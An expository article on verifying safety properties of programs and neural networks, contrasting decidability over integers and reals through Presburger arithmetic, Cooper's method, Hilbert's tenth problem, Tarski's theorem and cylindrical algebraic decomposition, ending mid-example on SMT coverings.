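# Verifying safety properties over integers and other discrete domains by way of the real numbers

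## Safety properties, integers and real numbers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a program, circuit or trained neural network behaves on every input. These systems compute mostly with discrete values, such as integers, machine numbers with a fixed number of bits, characters and words. The proofs, however, often use the real numbers, which also include values between the integers, such as 9.5 and √2. For a large class of questions, an algorithm exists over the reals but not over the integers, and where both have one, the algorithm for the reals is often faster. Verification tools therefore replace a question about integers with a similar one about reals, and their users take the answer as a fact about the original system, an inference that is sometimes correct but can be badly wrong.

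### A counter that must not pass its limit

A simple example is a program that controls the barrier of a car park with 10 spaces. It stores one integer, x, the number of cars inside. At opening time, x is the number of cars that stayed overnight, which can be anything from 0 to 10. Each time a car drives up, the program lifts the barrier and adds 1 to x if x < 10; otherwise it leaves the barrier down and x unchanged. To keep the example small, we assume that no car leaves before closing time.

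A *state* of the program is the values of all its variables at one moment, which here means just the value of x. A *step* is a single action that leads from one state to the next, and a *run* is a whole sequence of states that begins at a permitted start and proceeds by steps. On a morning that starts with 8 cars inside, the run is 8, 9, 10, 10, 10 and so on. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat every run as infinite by repeating the last state forever when a program stops, so they don't have to treat programs that stop separately.

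The owner wants the count never to exceed 10. As a formula:

for all runs s₀, s₁, s₂, … and for all i ≥ 0: x(sᵢ) ≤ 10,

where x(sᵢ) is the value of x in state sᵢ. This is a *safety property*, a claim that no run of a system ever reaches a bad state. Whoever writes the property decides which states are bad; here they are the states with x ≥ 11.

Alpern and Schneider start from something wider. For them a property is any set P of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property when all its runs belong to P. P is a safety property when the following holds:

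for every sequence σ outside P there is a number i such that, for every infinite sequence β, the first i states of σ followed by β also lie outside P.

In *Safety and Liveness*, Tripakis (2019) calls those first i states a bad prefix. If a faulty version of the counter went 9, 10, 11, those three states would be a bad prefix, since nothing the program did afterwards could undo the eleventh car. The wider definition also includes claims such as "the program serves requests in the order of their arrival", where the current state may look correct and the violation can be seen only in the history. The two definitions coincide once the state includes the relevant history, for instance a list of arrivals.

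"Every car that arrives eventually gets in" is what Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property. No finite stretch of a run refutes it, because the barrier could still lift however long a driver has waited. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns the example into a safety property, "every car that arrives gets in within five minutes", because a failure can be observed as soon as the deadline has passed.

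The two classes need different proofs. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, gave a formal footing to a rule that people in the field already followed: a safety property calls for an invariance argument, which shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. For the counter the condition is x ≤ 10. It holds at opening time, and x changes only when x < 10, so everything rests on one line:

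for all integers x: if x < 10, then x + 1 ≤ 10.

The line is true because the largest integer below 10 is 9. A claim about whole runs has become a claim about a single step, which is the kind a verification tool usually passes to an algorithm.

### Where testing runs out

Testing alone can verify the program for one small car park. The domain of x, the set of values it can take, has 11 members, so a tester can start the program at each of them and check that it settles at 10. Testing every case in a finite domain is itself a proof. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds this qualification to its title, a saying from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra.

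Dijkstra drew the saying from a finite case, though, and his example shows why finiteness helps so little. His university had a machine with circuitry for multiplying two 27-bit integers, of which there are 2⁵⁴ pairs. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so testing every pair would take more than 10,000 years, as Dijkstra (1970) calculated in *Notes on Structured Programming*. Faster hardware makes exhaustive testing possible for more cases, but not for all finite ones. At a billion multiplications a second, testing the same 2⁵⁴ pairs would take about 208 days, which is feasible, but testing all 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit integers would take around 10²² years.

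An airworthiness directive in the Federal Register (2015) concerned the Boeing 787, whose generator control units contained a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into a failsafe mode. If all four main units had started together, they would all enter this mode together, and the aircraft would lose its alternating current in any phase of flight. The directive does not give the counter's width, but a fair guess is a signed 32-bit count of hundredths of a second, which would overflow after 2³¹/100 seconds, or 248.55 days. Boeing reported the fault from laboratory testing. This fits Dijkstra's saying that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, since a 247-day test from a fresh start would not have revealed the fault. The directive required operators to switch the power off at least every 120 days, and a later rule, the FAA's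 *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), required new software for the units.

Now suppose that the manufacturer of the barrier sells its program to car parks of every size N. The line to prove becomes:

for all integers N and x: if x < N, then x + 1 ≤ N.

No finite set of tests can cover this domain, because it is infinite. It is *countable*, however, which means that its members can be put in a list where each has a definite place, as the integers can in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. A machine that checks the members in order will eventually find a violation if there is one. If there is none, the machine will run forever without proving anything about the members it has not yet checked.

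Number theory has sharper examples. Poonen's *Undecidability in Number Theory* opens by asking which numbers are sums of three cubes of integers, negative integers included. It is easy to see that 29 = 3³ + 1³ + 1³. The smallest solution for 30 contains two ten-digit numbers and a nine-digit one, and nobody knew it until 1999. Nobody had found a solution for 33 when Poonen wrote in 2008; Andrew Booker found one in 2019, with three sixteen-digit numbers. A search for 31 would never end, because a cube leaves remainder 0, 1 or 8 on division by 9, so three cubes can never add up to a number with remainder 4, such as 31. Searching alone cannot show this, since the search for 33 had also found nothing until Booker succeeded.

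### Theories, decidability and verdicts

Whether a mechanical method can replace such noticing depends on the number system and the symbols used. In logic, a *theory* is the set of true sentences about a given number system that are written with given symbols, such as the integers with addition and order, or the reals with addition, multiplication and order. The sentences may also contain "for all", "there exists", "and", "or" and "not". A theory is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops and correctly determines whether any given sentence in those symbols is true. Poonen informally describes an algorithm as a finite program on a computer with unlimited time and memory and no hardware faults, so an undecidable theory is one that no program can decide, even without those practical limits.

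The subject rests on the fact that the truth of statements about addition and multiplication is decidable over the reals but undecidable over the integers. *Undecidability in number theory* (Koenigsmann, 2013) presents both Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem for the integers and Alfred Tarski's theorem for the reals, which dates from around the same time.

Although the integers are part of the real line, a method for the reals does not cover them, because addition, multiplication and order over the reals cannot express the condition "x is an integer". If they could, anyone could translate a question about integers into one about reals and use Tarski's algorithm to answer it, which would contradict Gödel's result. The algorithm can answer the question that remains without that condition. For example, the equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 31 has a real solution in which x is the cube root of 31 and y and z are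 0. The same construction works for any number on the right-hand side, so here we learn nothing about the integers from the answer over the reals.

Some other questions are decidable. Koenigsmann points to number-theoretic problems that reduce to problems about the reals together with the p-adic numbers, which are number systems built to track divisibility by powers of a prime p. The reals and the p-adic numbers both have decidable theories, so a problem with such a reduction is decidable too. (The division by 9 above is a small piece of p-adic information, with p = 3.) The car-park formula is easier still because it contains no multiplication, and the theory of the integers with only addition and order is decidable.

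A verifier is a program that takes a system and a property and returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". With "unsafe" it often also returns a *counterexample*, a particular input or run that violates the property. A verifier is *sound* if every "safe" verdict it gives is true, and *complete* if it proves every true property of the kind it handles. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define both terms this way for neural networks in *No Soundness in the Real World*, and warn that other authors have used them differently.

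Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "safe" is complete. Szász and colleagues add a less trivial example: a method that searches for violations and reports "safe" when it finds none is complete, provided that it runs the system as deployed, because a system without violations will always pass. The method is not sound because it can miss violations, which was Dijkstra's complaint about testing. For arbitrary claims about integers with multiplication, undecidability means that no verifier can be sound, complete and certain to stop. Over the reals, a verifier can be all three, at least in principle, which is why it is tempting to move the question there.

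### Three uses of a real-valued proxy

A *real-valued proxy* is a question over the reals that someone answers in place of a question over integers, machine numbers or symbols. The phrase covers three practices that share little beyond their use of the real numbers.

The simplest proxy is the *real relaxation*, which keeps every constraint but lets integer variables take real values. In the relaxed car park, x may start at any real number from 0 to 10. If x starts at 9.5, the barrier lifts because 9.5 < 10, and the program adds 1, which takes x to 10.5 and over the limit. The actual car park cannot start with 9.5 cars, so this is a *spurious counterexample*, a violation that exists in the proxy but that the discrete system cannot produce. Spurious counterexamples can prevent us from proving a correct program safe. For the counter, however, the relaxation cannot make an unsafe program appear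 safe, because every run with integers is also a run of the relaxed program.

In the second practice, real arithmetic stands in for machine arithmetic. The *idealised network* is a function over the reals, computed exactly. The *deployed network* is the same network as a machine computes it, with rounding and a particular order of operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which has too few bits to hold 2²⁴ + 1. A car-park program that stored x in single precision, with the usual rounding to the nearest number, would stick at 16,777,216 and go on admitting cars after any larger car park was full. Machine numbers are among the reals, just as integers are, but machine addition is a different operation from real addition, so the argument about the relaxed counter does not carry over. A "safe" verdict correctly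 proved for the idealised network can therefore be false of the deployed one. Rounding inside the verifier can also make its verdicts wrong. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents concrete cases in which two verifiers of real-valued networks were unsound.

The third practice starts with data that are not numbers, such as text. A language model or text classifier turns each word or sentence into an *embedding*, a list of real numbers that represents a point in a many-dimensional space, and a verifier can then check all the points in some region. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang and colleagues, 2019) models swaps of characters or synonyms as a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to many dimensions, and computes bounds on how far any point inside it could change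 a classifier's prediction. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) works with whole sentences. In one of its cases, a chatbot must recognise every way of asking whether it is human, from "Are you a Robot?" to "Am i texting to a real human?", and the paper draws boxes around the points that belong to such questions. Usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region belong to any valid sentence, so a correct proof about infinitely many points may cover almost nothing that a person would type. Casadio and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap.

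## Which questions about integers an algorithm can settle

An algorithm can settle questions about integers that involve only addition and order, so a verifier can answer them without using the reals. Mojżesz Presburger, a student of Tarski's in Warsaw, published the proof in 1929, and the theory of the integers with addition and order is now called *Presburger arithmetic*. Its formulas may multiply a variable by a fixed number, since 3x is short for x + x + x, but may not multiply two variables together. Haase, in *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic*, repeats a legend that Presburger got only a master's degree for this work because Tarski thought the result too simple for a doctorate, but adds that the evidence for it is insufficient.

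Presburger's proof uses *quantifier elimination*, which rewrites a formula with "for all" or "there exists" into an equivalent one without them. Removing every quantifier from a sentence leaves only statements about particular numbers, such as 3 < 5, which an algorithm can check by simple calculation. Most introductory texts teach the version that David Cooper published in 1972.

### Cooper's method

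Take the formula

there is an integer x with b > 2x > a,

where a and b are integers that we have not yet fixed. The aim is an equivalent condition on a and b alone.

The coefficient 2 goes first. Put y = 2x. As x runs through the integers, y runs through the even integers, so the formula becomes

there is an integer y with b > y > a, and 2 divides y.

This still leaves infinitely many values of y to try, but two of them are enough. Suppose that some y works and is greater than a + 2. Then y − 2 works too, because it is even, still above a and even further below b. Repeating the subtraction brings us down to a + 1 or a + 2, so the formula is equivalent to

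(2 divides a + 1 and b > a + 1) or (2 divides a + 2 and b > a + 2).

Over the reals, the same formula reduces to b > a, because there is always a real number between a and a larger b, and x can be half that number. The integer and real answers differ when b = a + 1, and also when b = a + 2 and a is even. For example, with a = 4 and b = 6, the only integer in between is 5, so x would have to be 2.5.

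Chaieb and Nipkow, in *Generic Proof Synthesis for Presburger Arithmetic*, state the general theorem. To prepare a formula, multiply its comparisons until x has the same coefficient l everywhere (up to sign), then replace l·x by x and add the condition "l divides x". Call the result P. Let δ be the least common multiple of all the divisors in P's divisibility conditions on x, and let B be the set of lower bounds that P places on x. Then some integer x satisfies P exactly when at least one of these holds:

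- P(t + j) is true for some t in B and some j from 1 to δ;
- P₋∞(j) is true for some j from 1 to δ.

The formula P₋∞ is P for sufficiently large negative x, where every upper bound on x is true, every lower bound is false, and the divisibility conditions are unchanged. In the example, δ is 2 and B contains only a. The lower bound makes P₋∞ false, so only the two trials above remain.

The method eliminates "for all x" by rewriting it as "there is no x for which the opposite holds", and it works from the innermost quantifier outwards. The claim about car parks of every size N, "if x < N, then x + 1 ≤ N", would be violated by an integer x with N − 1 < x < N. There are no divisibility conditions, so δ is 1, and the only lower bound is N − 1. The single candidate is therefore x = N, which is not a violation because N < N is false. This one check verifies the program for car parks of every size.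 Over the reals, the condition for a violation reduces to N − 1 < N, which is always true, and this produced the spurious counterexample with 9.5 cars.

A sentence can also be true over the reals but false over the integers, such as "for every a there is an x with a + 2 > 2x > a". Over the integers, Cooper's method reduces the inner part to "2 divides a + 1", which fails for every even a.

Joseph Fourier eliminated variables from linear inequalities over the reals in 1826, and Haase traces the core of Presburger's method for the integers back to him. Presburger's method differs from Fourier's only in using divisibility conditions. Presburger had to add the symbols "2 divides", "3 divides" and so on to the language, because without them "there is an x with y = 2x", which means that y is even, would have no quantifier-free equivalent.

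### What a decision costs

Each elimination can make the formula much longer, and the next one starts from that longer formula. Derek Oppen showed in the 1970s that Cooper's method still decides any sentence of length n within 2^(2^(2^(pn))) steps, for some constant p. *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, a 1974 paper by Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin reprinted in 1998, proves that there is a constant c > 0 such that any decision procedure needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentence of length n, for every sufficiently large n. This holds even if the procedure can guess and always guesses correctly. For addition over the reals, their lower bound is 2^(cn).

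The lower bound rests on a trick for describing huge numbers with short formulas, which Chistikov (2026), in *Three views on Presburger arithmetic*, sets out in a few lines. Let F₀(x, y) mean x = 2y. To square the factor, we could define F₁(x, y) as "there is a z with F₀(x, z) and F₀(z, y)", which means x = 4y. But each such step writes the previous formula twice, so the length would double every time. Fischer and Rabin wrote it once:

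Fₙ₊₁(x, y) is the formula "there is a z such that for all u and v, if (u, v) is (x, z) or (z, y), then Fₙ(u, v)."

Each level now adds the same small number of symbols but squares the factor, so Fₙ has length proportional to n and means x = 2^(2ⁿ)·y. Ten levels give a factor of 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits. Over the integers, Fischer and Rabin could go one exponential further, which let a short formula describe an extremely long computation.

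Every level of the trick also adds a "there exists" followed by a "for all". A switch between these quantifiers is called an *alternation*, and the extreme running times arise only when the number of alternations is unbounded. Most formulas in verification have few. The easiest to decide have a single block of "there exists", which is essentially the problem of integer linear programming, as Chistikov (2024) explains in *An Introduction to the Theory of Linear Integer Arithmetic*. This problem is in NP, which means that each "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. Here the certificate is a solution, because a solvable system of linear inequalities always has a solution whose number of digits is polynomial in the size of the system. The problem is also NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as everything else in NP, so the known algorithms can take exponential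 time. If the number of variables is fixed in advance, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

A question with two blocks is the coin problem. With coins of 3 and 5, from which amount on can we pay everything exactly? The condition on x is

for all y > x there are z₁, z₂ ≥ 0 with y = 3z₁ + 5z₂,

and the smallest x that satisfies it is 7. For sentences with two blocks of any length the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* (2014) puts the saving from any fixed number of alternations at roughly one exponential compared with the full theory. Haase, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic*, found a further saving inside the elimination itself. All earlier procedures needed doubly exponential time to remove one block of "there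 exists", and some of the literature claimed that nothing faster was possible. The new procedure does it in singly exponential time.

The car-park line is among the easiest properties to check, since a violation can be stated with a single "there exists". Current solvers handle large formulas of that kind, but can fail on a tiny formula with two alternations between "there exists" and "for all". The choice of method also matters. J. Richard Büchi showed in 1960 that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can replace quantifier elimination. To check x + y = z, it reads the three numbers digit by digit from the right and needs only two states, to track whether there is a carry. Haase reports that a simple program based on this method outperformed the quantifier elimination in Z3, a widely used solver, by orders of magnitude on small coin problems.

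### Multiplication and the halting problem

David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical method that would settle every mathematical statement, and he saw Presburger's theorem as a first step towards it. The obvious next step was to allow the multiplication of variables, but Hilbert's plan failed at that step because a formula about integers that includes multiplication can describe the entire run of a program.

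The difficulty is that a run may have any number of states, whereas a formula has a fixed number of variables. Gödel found a way to pack a sequence of any length into two integers, c and d. The entry in place i is the remainder of c on division by 1 + (i + 1)·d. For the car-park run 8, 9, 10, the pair c = 723 and d = 10 works. The divisors are 11, 21 and 31, and

723 = 65·11 + 8, 723 = 34·21 + 9, 723 = 23·31 + 10.

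A suitable pair exists for every finite sequence. If we choose d well, no two of the divisors share a factor, so by the Chinese remainder theorem some number c has the remainders we want. The definition multiplies variables in two places, in (i + 1)·d and in the product of quotient and divisor, so Presburger arithmetic cannot express it.

Now take any program whose variables hold integers of unlimited size. If it has several variables, use one pair for each. The sentence "this program eventually stops" becomes:

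there are c, d and n such that entry 0 is the starting state, entry i + 1 follows from entry i by one step of the program for every i < n, and entry n is a state where the program has stopped.

An algorithm that could decide every sentence about the integers with addition and multiplication would therefore solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if the program stops, and stops if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop. So H cannot exist, and the theory of the integers with addition and multiplication is undecidable.

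Replacing the last condition in the sentence with "entry n is a bad state" makes the sentence true exactly when the program is unsafe. No algorithm can decide the new sentence for all programs.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 also follows, although Gödel's own proof came before Turing's and used a different method. If a system of axioms for addition and multiplication has only true theorems and a computer can check its proofs, then some true sentences have no proof in it. Otherwise we could settle any sentence by going through all possible proofs in order of length until we found a proof of the sentence or its negation, and the theory would be decidable. Some of these sentences concern safety. For every such system, there is a program that never reaches a bad state but that the axioms cannot prove safe. Otherwise we could decide safety by running the program while searching for a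 proof that it is safe. Adding axioms gives proofs for more programs, but the same argument applies to the larger system. Presburger arithmetic does not have this limitation, because Presburger gave axioms from which every sentence or its negation follows.

### Polynomial equations

With addition alone, restricting the quantifiers to one block lowered the complexity from triply exponential time to NP. With multiplication as well, the question is whether the same restriction makes arithmetic decidable. The simplest form of this question is Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900, which was to find a method for determining whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution.

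Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson did much of the work towards the answer, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed it in 1970. Their theorem concerns *listable* sets, those whose members a program can print one after another, possibly forever and in any order:

for every listable set S of natural numbers there is a polynomial p with integer coefficients such that a belongs to S if and only if p(a, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 for some integers x₁, …, xₖ.

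If all programs are numbered, the set S of the numbers of those that stop is listable, because a computer can run all programs in turns, a few steps at a time, and print the number of each one that stops. By the theorem there is a polynomial equation for S, and an algorithm that could tell for which a it has a solution would solve the halting problem. Since the halting problem is undecidable, the method Hilbert asked for does not exist. The equation is a formula with a single block of "there exists", so this fragment is already undecidable, as *On the Decidability of Presburger Arithmetic Expanded with Powers* (2024) points out.

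Safety is undecidable even for loop-free programs that read k integers, compute the value of a polynomial and enter a bad state if the result is 0. No algorithm can compute, from the coefficients of a polynomial equation, a limit below which a solution must lie if there is one, because trying every value up to the limit would then settle whether the equation has a solution. Linear systems have such a limit, which places them in NP. The sixteen-digit solution for 33 as a sum of three cubes gives an idea of how large the first solution of a short polynomial equation can be. Even where an algorithm exists, it may be slow. Haase notes that deciding whether ax + by² = c has a solution in natural numbers is NP-hard.

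Whether an algorithm can determine if a polynomial equation has a solution depends on which numbers count as solutions. Tarski's algorithm does this for every polynomial equation over the real numbers. Peter Koymans and Carlo Pagano proved in 2024 that, for every number field, no algorithm can do this over the field's ring of integers. One such ring consists of the numbers a + b√2 with integer a and b. The question was still open for the rational numbers when they wrote.

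### Between addition and multiplication

Many programs need more than addition but less than full multiplication, for example to shift bits, truncate numbers to a given width or compute addresses in a table. Logicians have therefore added operations weaker than multiplication to Presburger arithmetic, one at a time, to see what remains decidable.

| Added to addition and order | All sentences | One block of "there exists" |
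|---|---|---|
| nothing | decidable | NP-complete |
| the function 2ˣ | decidable, at tower cost | in NP |
| "x is the largest power of 2 that divides y" | decidable, at tower cost | decidable |
| "x is a power of 2" and "x is a power of 3" | undecidable | decidable |
| "x is the largest power of 2 that divides y", and the same for 3 | undecidable | decidable |
| "x divides y" for two variables | undecidable | decidable, NP-hard |
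| multiplication | undecidable | undecidable |

"Tower cost" means a running time of 2^(2^(2^…)), a tower whose height grows with the length of the formula. *The complexity of Presburger arithmetic with power or powers* (2023) notes that its results for powers of 2 also hold for any larger base.

Deciding whether constraints with 2ˣ have a solution is in NP, which is surprising because the solutions can be too long to write down. The constraints a = 2, b = 2ᵃ, c = 2ᵇ, d = 2ᶜ and e = 2ᵈ force e to be 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number of almost 20,000 digits, and each further constraint of this form adds a level to the tower of exponents. A solution in ordinary notation therefore cannot serve as the short certificate that NP requires. Chistikov, Mansutti and Starchak proved in 2024 that short certificates still exist, even if the constraints may also include y = z mod 2ˣ, the remainder of z on division by 2ˣ.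 Chistikov shows how to use these two operations to express that a number has v binary digits, or that its i-th bit is 1. A machine also computes this remainder when it keeps only the lowest x bits of z, so the constraints can describe machine arithmetic whose bit width is an unknown.

With a single base, the theory can be decided using automata. In binary, the largest power of 2 dividing y marks the position of the last 1 in y, and an automaton that reads binary digits can check that. It cannot do the same for powers of 3. Roger Villemaire proved in 1992 that the two predicates together can define multiplication, which makes the full theory undecidable. The fragment with one block of "there exists" remained open for more than thirty years, until *On existential Büchi arithmetic in two coprime bases* (Nieuwveld, 2026) proved it decidable for any two bases without a common factor. The proof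 uses quantifier elimination, as Presburger's did.

Another extension allows multiplication by one fixed unknown t, so a formula may contain t·x for any variable x, but no product of two other variables. *One-Parametric Presburger Arithmetic has Quantifier Elimination* (2025) proves that this extension has quantifier elimination. A natural use would be reasoning about a table stored row by row with t columns, where t is not known in advance and the entry in row i and column j has the address t·i + j.

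### Multiplication without addition

Arithmetic on the integers is undecidable with both addition and multiplication, but decidable with either alone. The theory of the positive integers with only multiplication, *Skolem arithmetic*, is decidable because every number is a product of primes. For example, the exponents in 12 = 2²·3 form the list (2, 1, 0), and those in 90 = 2·3²·5 form the list (1, 2, 1). Their product, 1080 = 2³·3³·5, has the list (3, 3, 1), which is the sum of the other two. Multiplying numbers adds their exponents place by place, and a decision method for Presburger arithmetic can be extended to such lists.

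Skolem arithmetic can express that one number divides another or that a number is prime. It cannot express x < N, so it has no sentence for the simplest safety property of a counter, and supplying what is missing makes it undecidable. Suppose we add only the operation S(x) = x + 1. For positive integers, x + y = z holds exactly when

S(x·z)·S(y·z) = S(z·z·S(x·y)).

For 2 + 3 = 5, both sides equal 176. Multiplying out the general equation leaves z·(x + y) = z², and dividing by z gives x + y = z. We can therefore define addition using multiplication and S, and so express the halting problem. Adding order instead of S leads to the same result, because S(x) is the smallest number greater than x.

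### Finite ranges

These limits do not apply when every variable has a finite range. With k variables of w bits each, there are 2^(wk) combinations of values, and a program can try them all. It can handle "there exists" and "for all" with nested loops, so the problem stays decidable even when the formula alternates between them or includes multiplication. The program needs little memory because it stores only the current values and its place in the formula. However, it can take a long time, since adding one bit to each variable multiplies the number of combinations by 2ᵏ.

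For this reason a verifier may use unlimited integers even for a program that never does. Cooper's method settled the car-park line for every N with one trial, while enumeration at 64 bits would have to check all 2¹²⁸ pairs of N and x. But an answer found for unlimited integers can be wrong for machine integers. For example, x + 1 is greater than x for every integer x, but on a machine where addition wraps around, adding 1 to the largest value produces the smallest.

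## Which questions about real numbers an algorithm can settle

Tarski's algorithm for the real numbers works no matter how often the quantifiers in a sentence alternate. He published it in 1948. Like Presburger's method, it uses quantifier elimination.

### Tarski's theorem

*Tarski's theorem* states that every formula built from polynomial equations and inequalities has an equivalent over the reals without quantifiers, and that an algorithm can compute it. Take the formula

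there is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0.

Completing the square turns the equation x² + bx + c = 0 into (x + b/2)² = (b² − 4c)/4. A real number is a square exactly when it is not negative, so the formula ∃x (x² + bx + c = 0) is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0.

This condition does not guarantee an integer root. It holds for b = 0 and c = −2, but the roots are √2 and −√2. If b and c are integers, an integer root exists exactly when b² − 4c is the square of an integer, and that condition contains another "there exists".

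Completing the square works only for degree 2. For the general case Tarski extended Sturm's theorem, a nineteenth-century rule for counting the real roots of a polynomial. For x² + bx + c, the rule produces a list of three expressions: the polynomial itself, its derivative 2x + b, and (b² − 4c)/4, which is the remainder from dividing the first by the second, with its sign reversed. The number of different real roots is the number of sign changes along the list when x is a very large negative number, minus the number when x is a very large positive one. The signs are

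- plus, minus and the sign of b² − 4c for large negative x;
- plus, plus and the sign of b² − 4c for large positive x.

If b² − 4c is positive, this gives 2 − 0 = 2 roots. If it is negative, we get 1 − 1 = 0, and if it is zero, we skip the zero and get 1 − 0 = 1. The number of roots therefore depends only on the sign of b² − 4c, which does not contain x. The same idea works for any degree, although the number of cases grows quickly.

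Tarski's proof uses only three facts about the real numbers. They form an ordered field, which is a number system with the usual rules for the four operations and for order, every positive number has a square root, and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. Any system with these properties is a *real closed field*, and all real closed fields satisfy the same sentences. The smallest one consists of the real algebraic numbers, which are the real roots of non-zero polynomials with integer coefficients. It contains √2 but not π. Polynomial constraints with integer coefficients that have a real solution therefore also have one in real algebraic numbers. A program can store such a number exactly, as a polynomial together with an interval that contains just one of its roots.

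The rational numbers come arbitrarily close to every real number, but they are not a real closed field because they lack roots such as √2. The decidability of real arithmetic therefore does not carry over to them, and Platzer's *First-Order Real Arithmetic* lists the theory of the rationals with addition and multiplication as undecidable.

### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

Tarski's procedure is far too slow to use, and no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time. In 1975 George Collins published a much faster method, *cylindrical algebraic decomposition* (CAD). It divides space into finitely many regions, called cells, where no polynomial in the formula changes sign within a cell. The formula is therefore true everywhere in a cell or false everywhere in it, so testing one point per cell is enough.

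Suppose we want to know whether there are real numbers x and y with

x² + y² < 1 and x + y > 3/2.

The first condition describes the inside of a circle, and the second describes everything above a sloping line.

The method begins with a projection, which replaces the polynomials in x and y with polynomials in x alone. The real roots of these new polynomials are the values of x where the picture can change. It changes where the upper and lower halves of the circle, y = √(1 − x²) and y = −√(1 − x²), meet, which is where 1 − x² = 0. It would also change wherever the line crossed the circle. Substituting y = 3/2 − x into x² + y² = 1 gives the equation for those crossings, 2x² − 3x + 5/4 = 0.

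The first equation has the roots −1 and 1. The second has no real roots, because its discriminant is 9 − 10 = −1, so the line does not meet the circle. The critical values are therefore x = −1 and x = 1, which divide the x-axis into five cells. We choose one sample value from each cell. In the lifting step, we substitute each sample value for x in the original polynomials, which leaves y as the only variable. The roots of the resulting polynomials divide the vertical line above the sample into points and intervals.

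| Cell on the x-axis | Sample | Roots in y | Cells above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < −1 | −2 | 7/2 | 3 |
| x = −1 | −1 | 0 and 5/2 | 5 |
| −1 < x < 1 | 0 | −1, 1 and 3/2 | 7 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 and 1/2 | 5 |
| x > 1 | 2 | −1/2 | 3 |

This makes 23 cells, and we test one point in each. Only the cell above x = 0 with y between −1 and 1 lies inside the circle. Its sample point is (0, 0), where x + y is 0, which is not more than 3/2. No cell satisfies both conditions, so no pair of real numbers does.

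One sample per cell is enough because a polynomial can change sign only where it is zero. Between neighbouring critical values, the curves where the polynomials are zero don't end or cross. The seven cells above x = 0 therefore continue, in the same order, above every x between −1 and 1. If we lower the bound from 3/2 to 1, the line crosses the circle, and the second equation becomes 2x² − 2x = 0, which adds the critical value 0. At the new sample x = 1/2, the line has height 1/2 and the circle about 0.87. Between them, y = 3/5 gives x² + y² = 0.61 and x + y = 1.1, so (1/2, 3/5) is a solution.

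A decomposition can also be used to eliminate quantifiers. The formula "there is a y with x² + y² < 1" is true on a cell of the x-axis if the inequality holds on at least one of the cells above it. This happens only for −1 < x < 1, so the formula is equivalent to −1 < x < 1, which has no quantifier. For "for all y", the inequality must hold on every cell above.

### The cost of multiplication

Each projection roughly squares the degree of the polynomials, so with n variables an initial degree of d can grow to d^(2ⁿ). James Davenport and Joos Heintz proved in 1988 that no method of quantifier elimination can avoid doubly exponential growth, because some formulas have no short equivalent without quantifiers. Fischer and Rabin's lower bound for the integers with addition alone grows about as fast, so in the worst case, deciding formulas about real numbers with multiplication is not much harder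 than deciding formulas about integers with only addition.

A verifier usually asks whether there is a bad state that the system can reach in one step, and this question uses only "there exists" quantifiers. John Canny and Dima Grigor'ev showed in 1988 that such questions can be settled with a polynomial amount of memory, as de Moura (2014) notes in his slides *Non-linear Arithmetic*. They are also NP-hard, because they can encode Boolean satisfiability. The equation x(x − 1) = 0 restricts a real variable to 0 or 1, so the variable can represent a logical one, and "x or y or z" becomes x + y + z > 0.

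Nobody knows whether these questions are in NP. A solution can be too long to serve as a certificate, as another of de Moura's examples shows:

x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≥ x₁², x₃ ≥ x₂², and so on.

The eleventh variable is already at least 2¹⁰²⁴, and each further constraint doubles the number of digits. Without multiplication between variables, this difficulty disappears, and an algorithm can solve a system of linear inequalities over the reals in polynomial time. Over the integers, the same problem is NP-complete.

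### How current solvers avoid the full decomposition

An SMT solver decides whether logical combinations of arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. One part proposes which constraints should hold, and another checks whether any real numbers satisfy them all. If none do, the second part returns a *conflict*, a set of constraints that cannot hold together, and the first part never proposes that combination again. A single run may need many such checks, and computing a complete decomposition for each would take too long.

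NLSAT, a method by Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura, chooses values for one variable at a time and builds a cell only around a choice that fails. *More is Less* (Promies, Nalbach and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the circle. If the solver assumes x² + y² < 1 and tries x = 2, it needs y² < −3, which is impossible. It then uses the projection to find how far around x = 2 the same reason applies, and learns that x ≤ 1 whenever x² + y² < 1. This rules out every x > 1 rather than only x = 2.

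Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues (2020) introduced a related method, which covers the x-axis with overlapping intervals. Babatunde, England and Sadeghimanesh (2026), in *Optimising Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings for use in SMT*, give a small example with the constraints

y > x + 1, y > 1 − x and y < 0.

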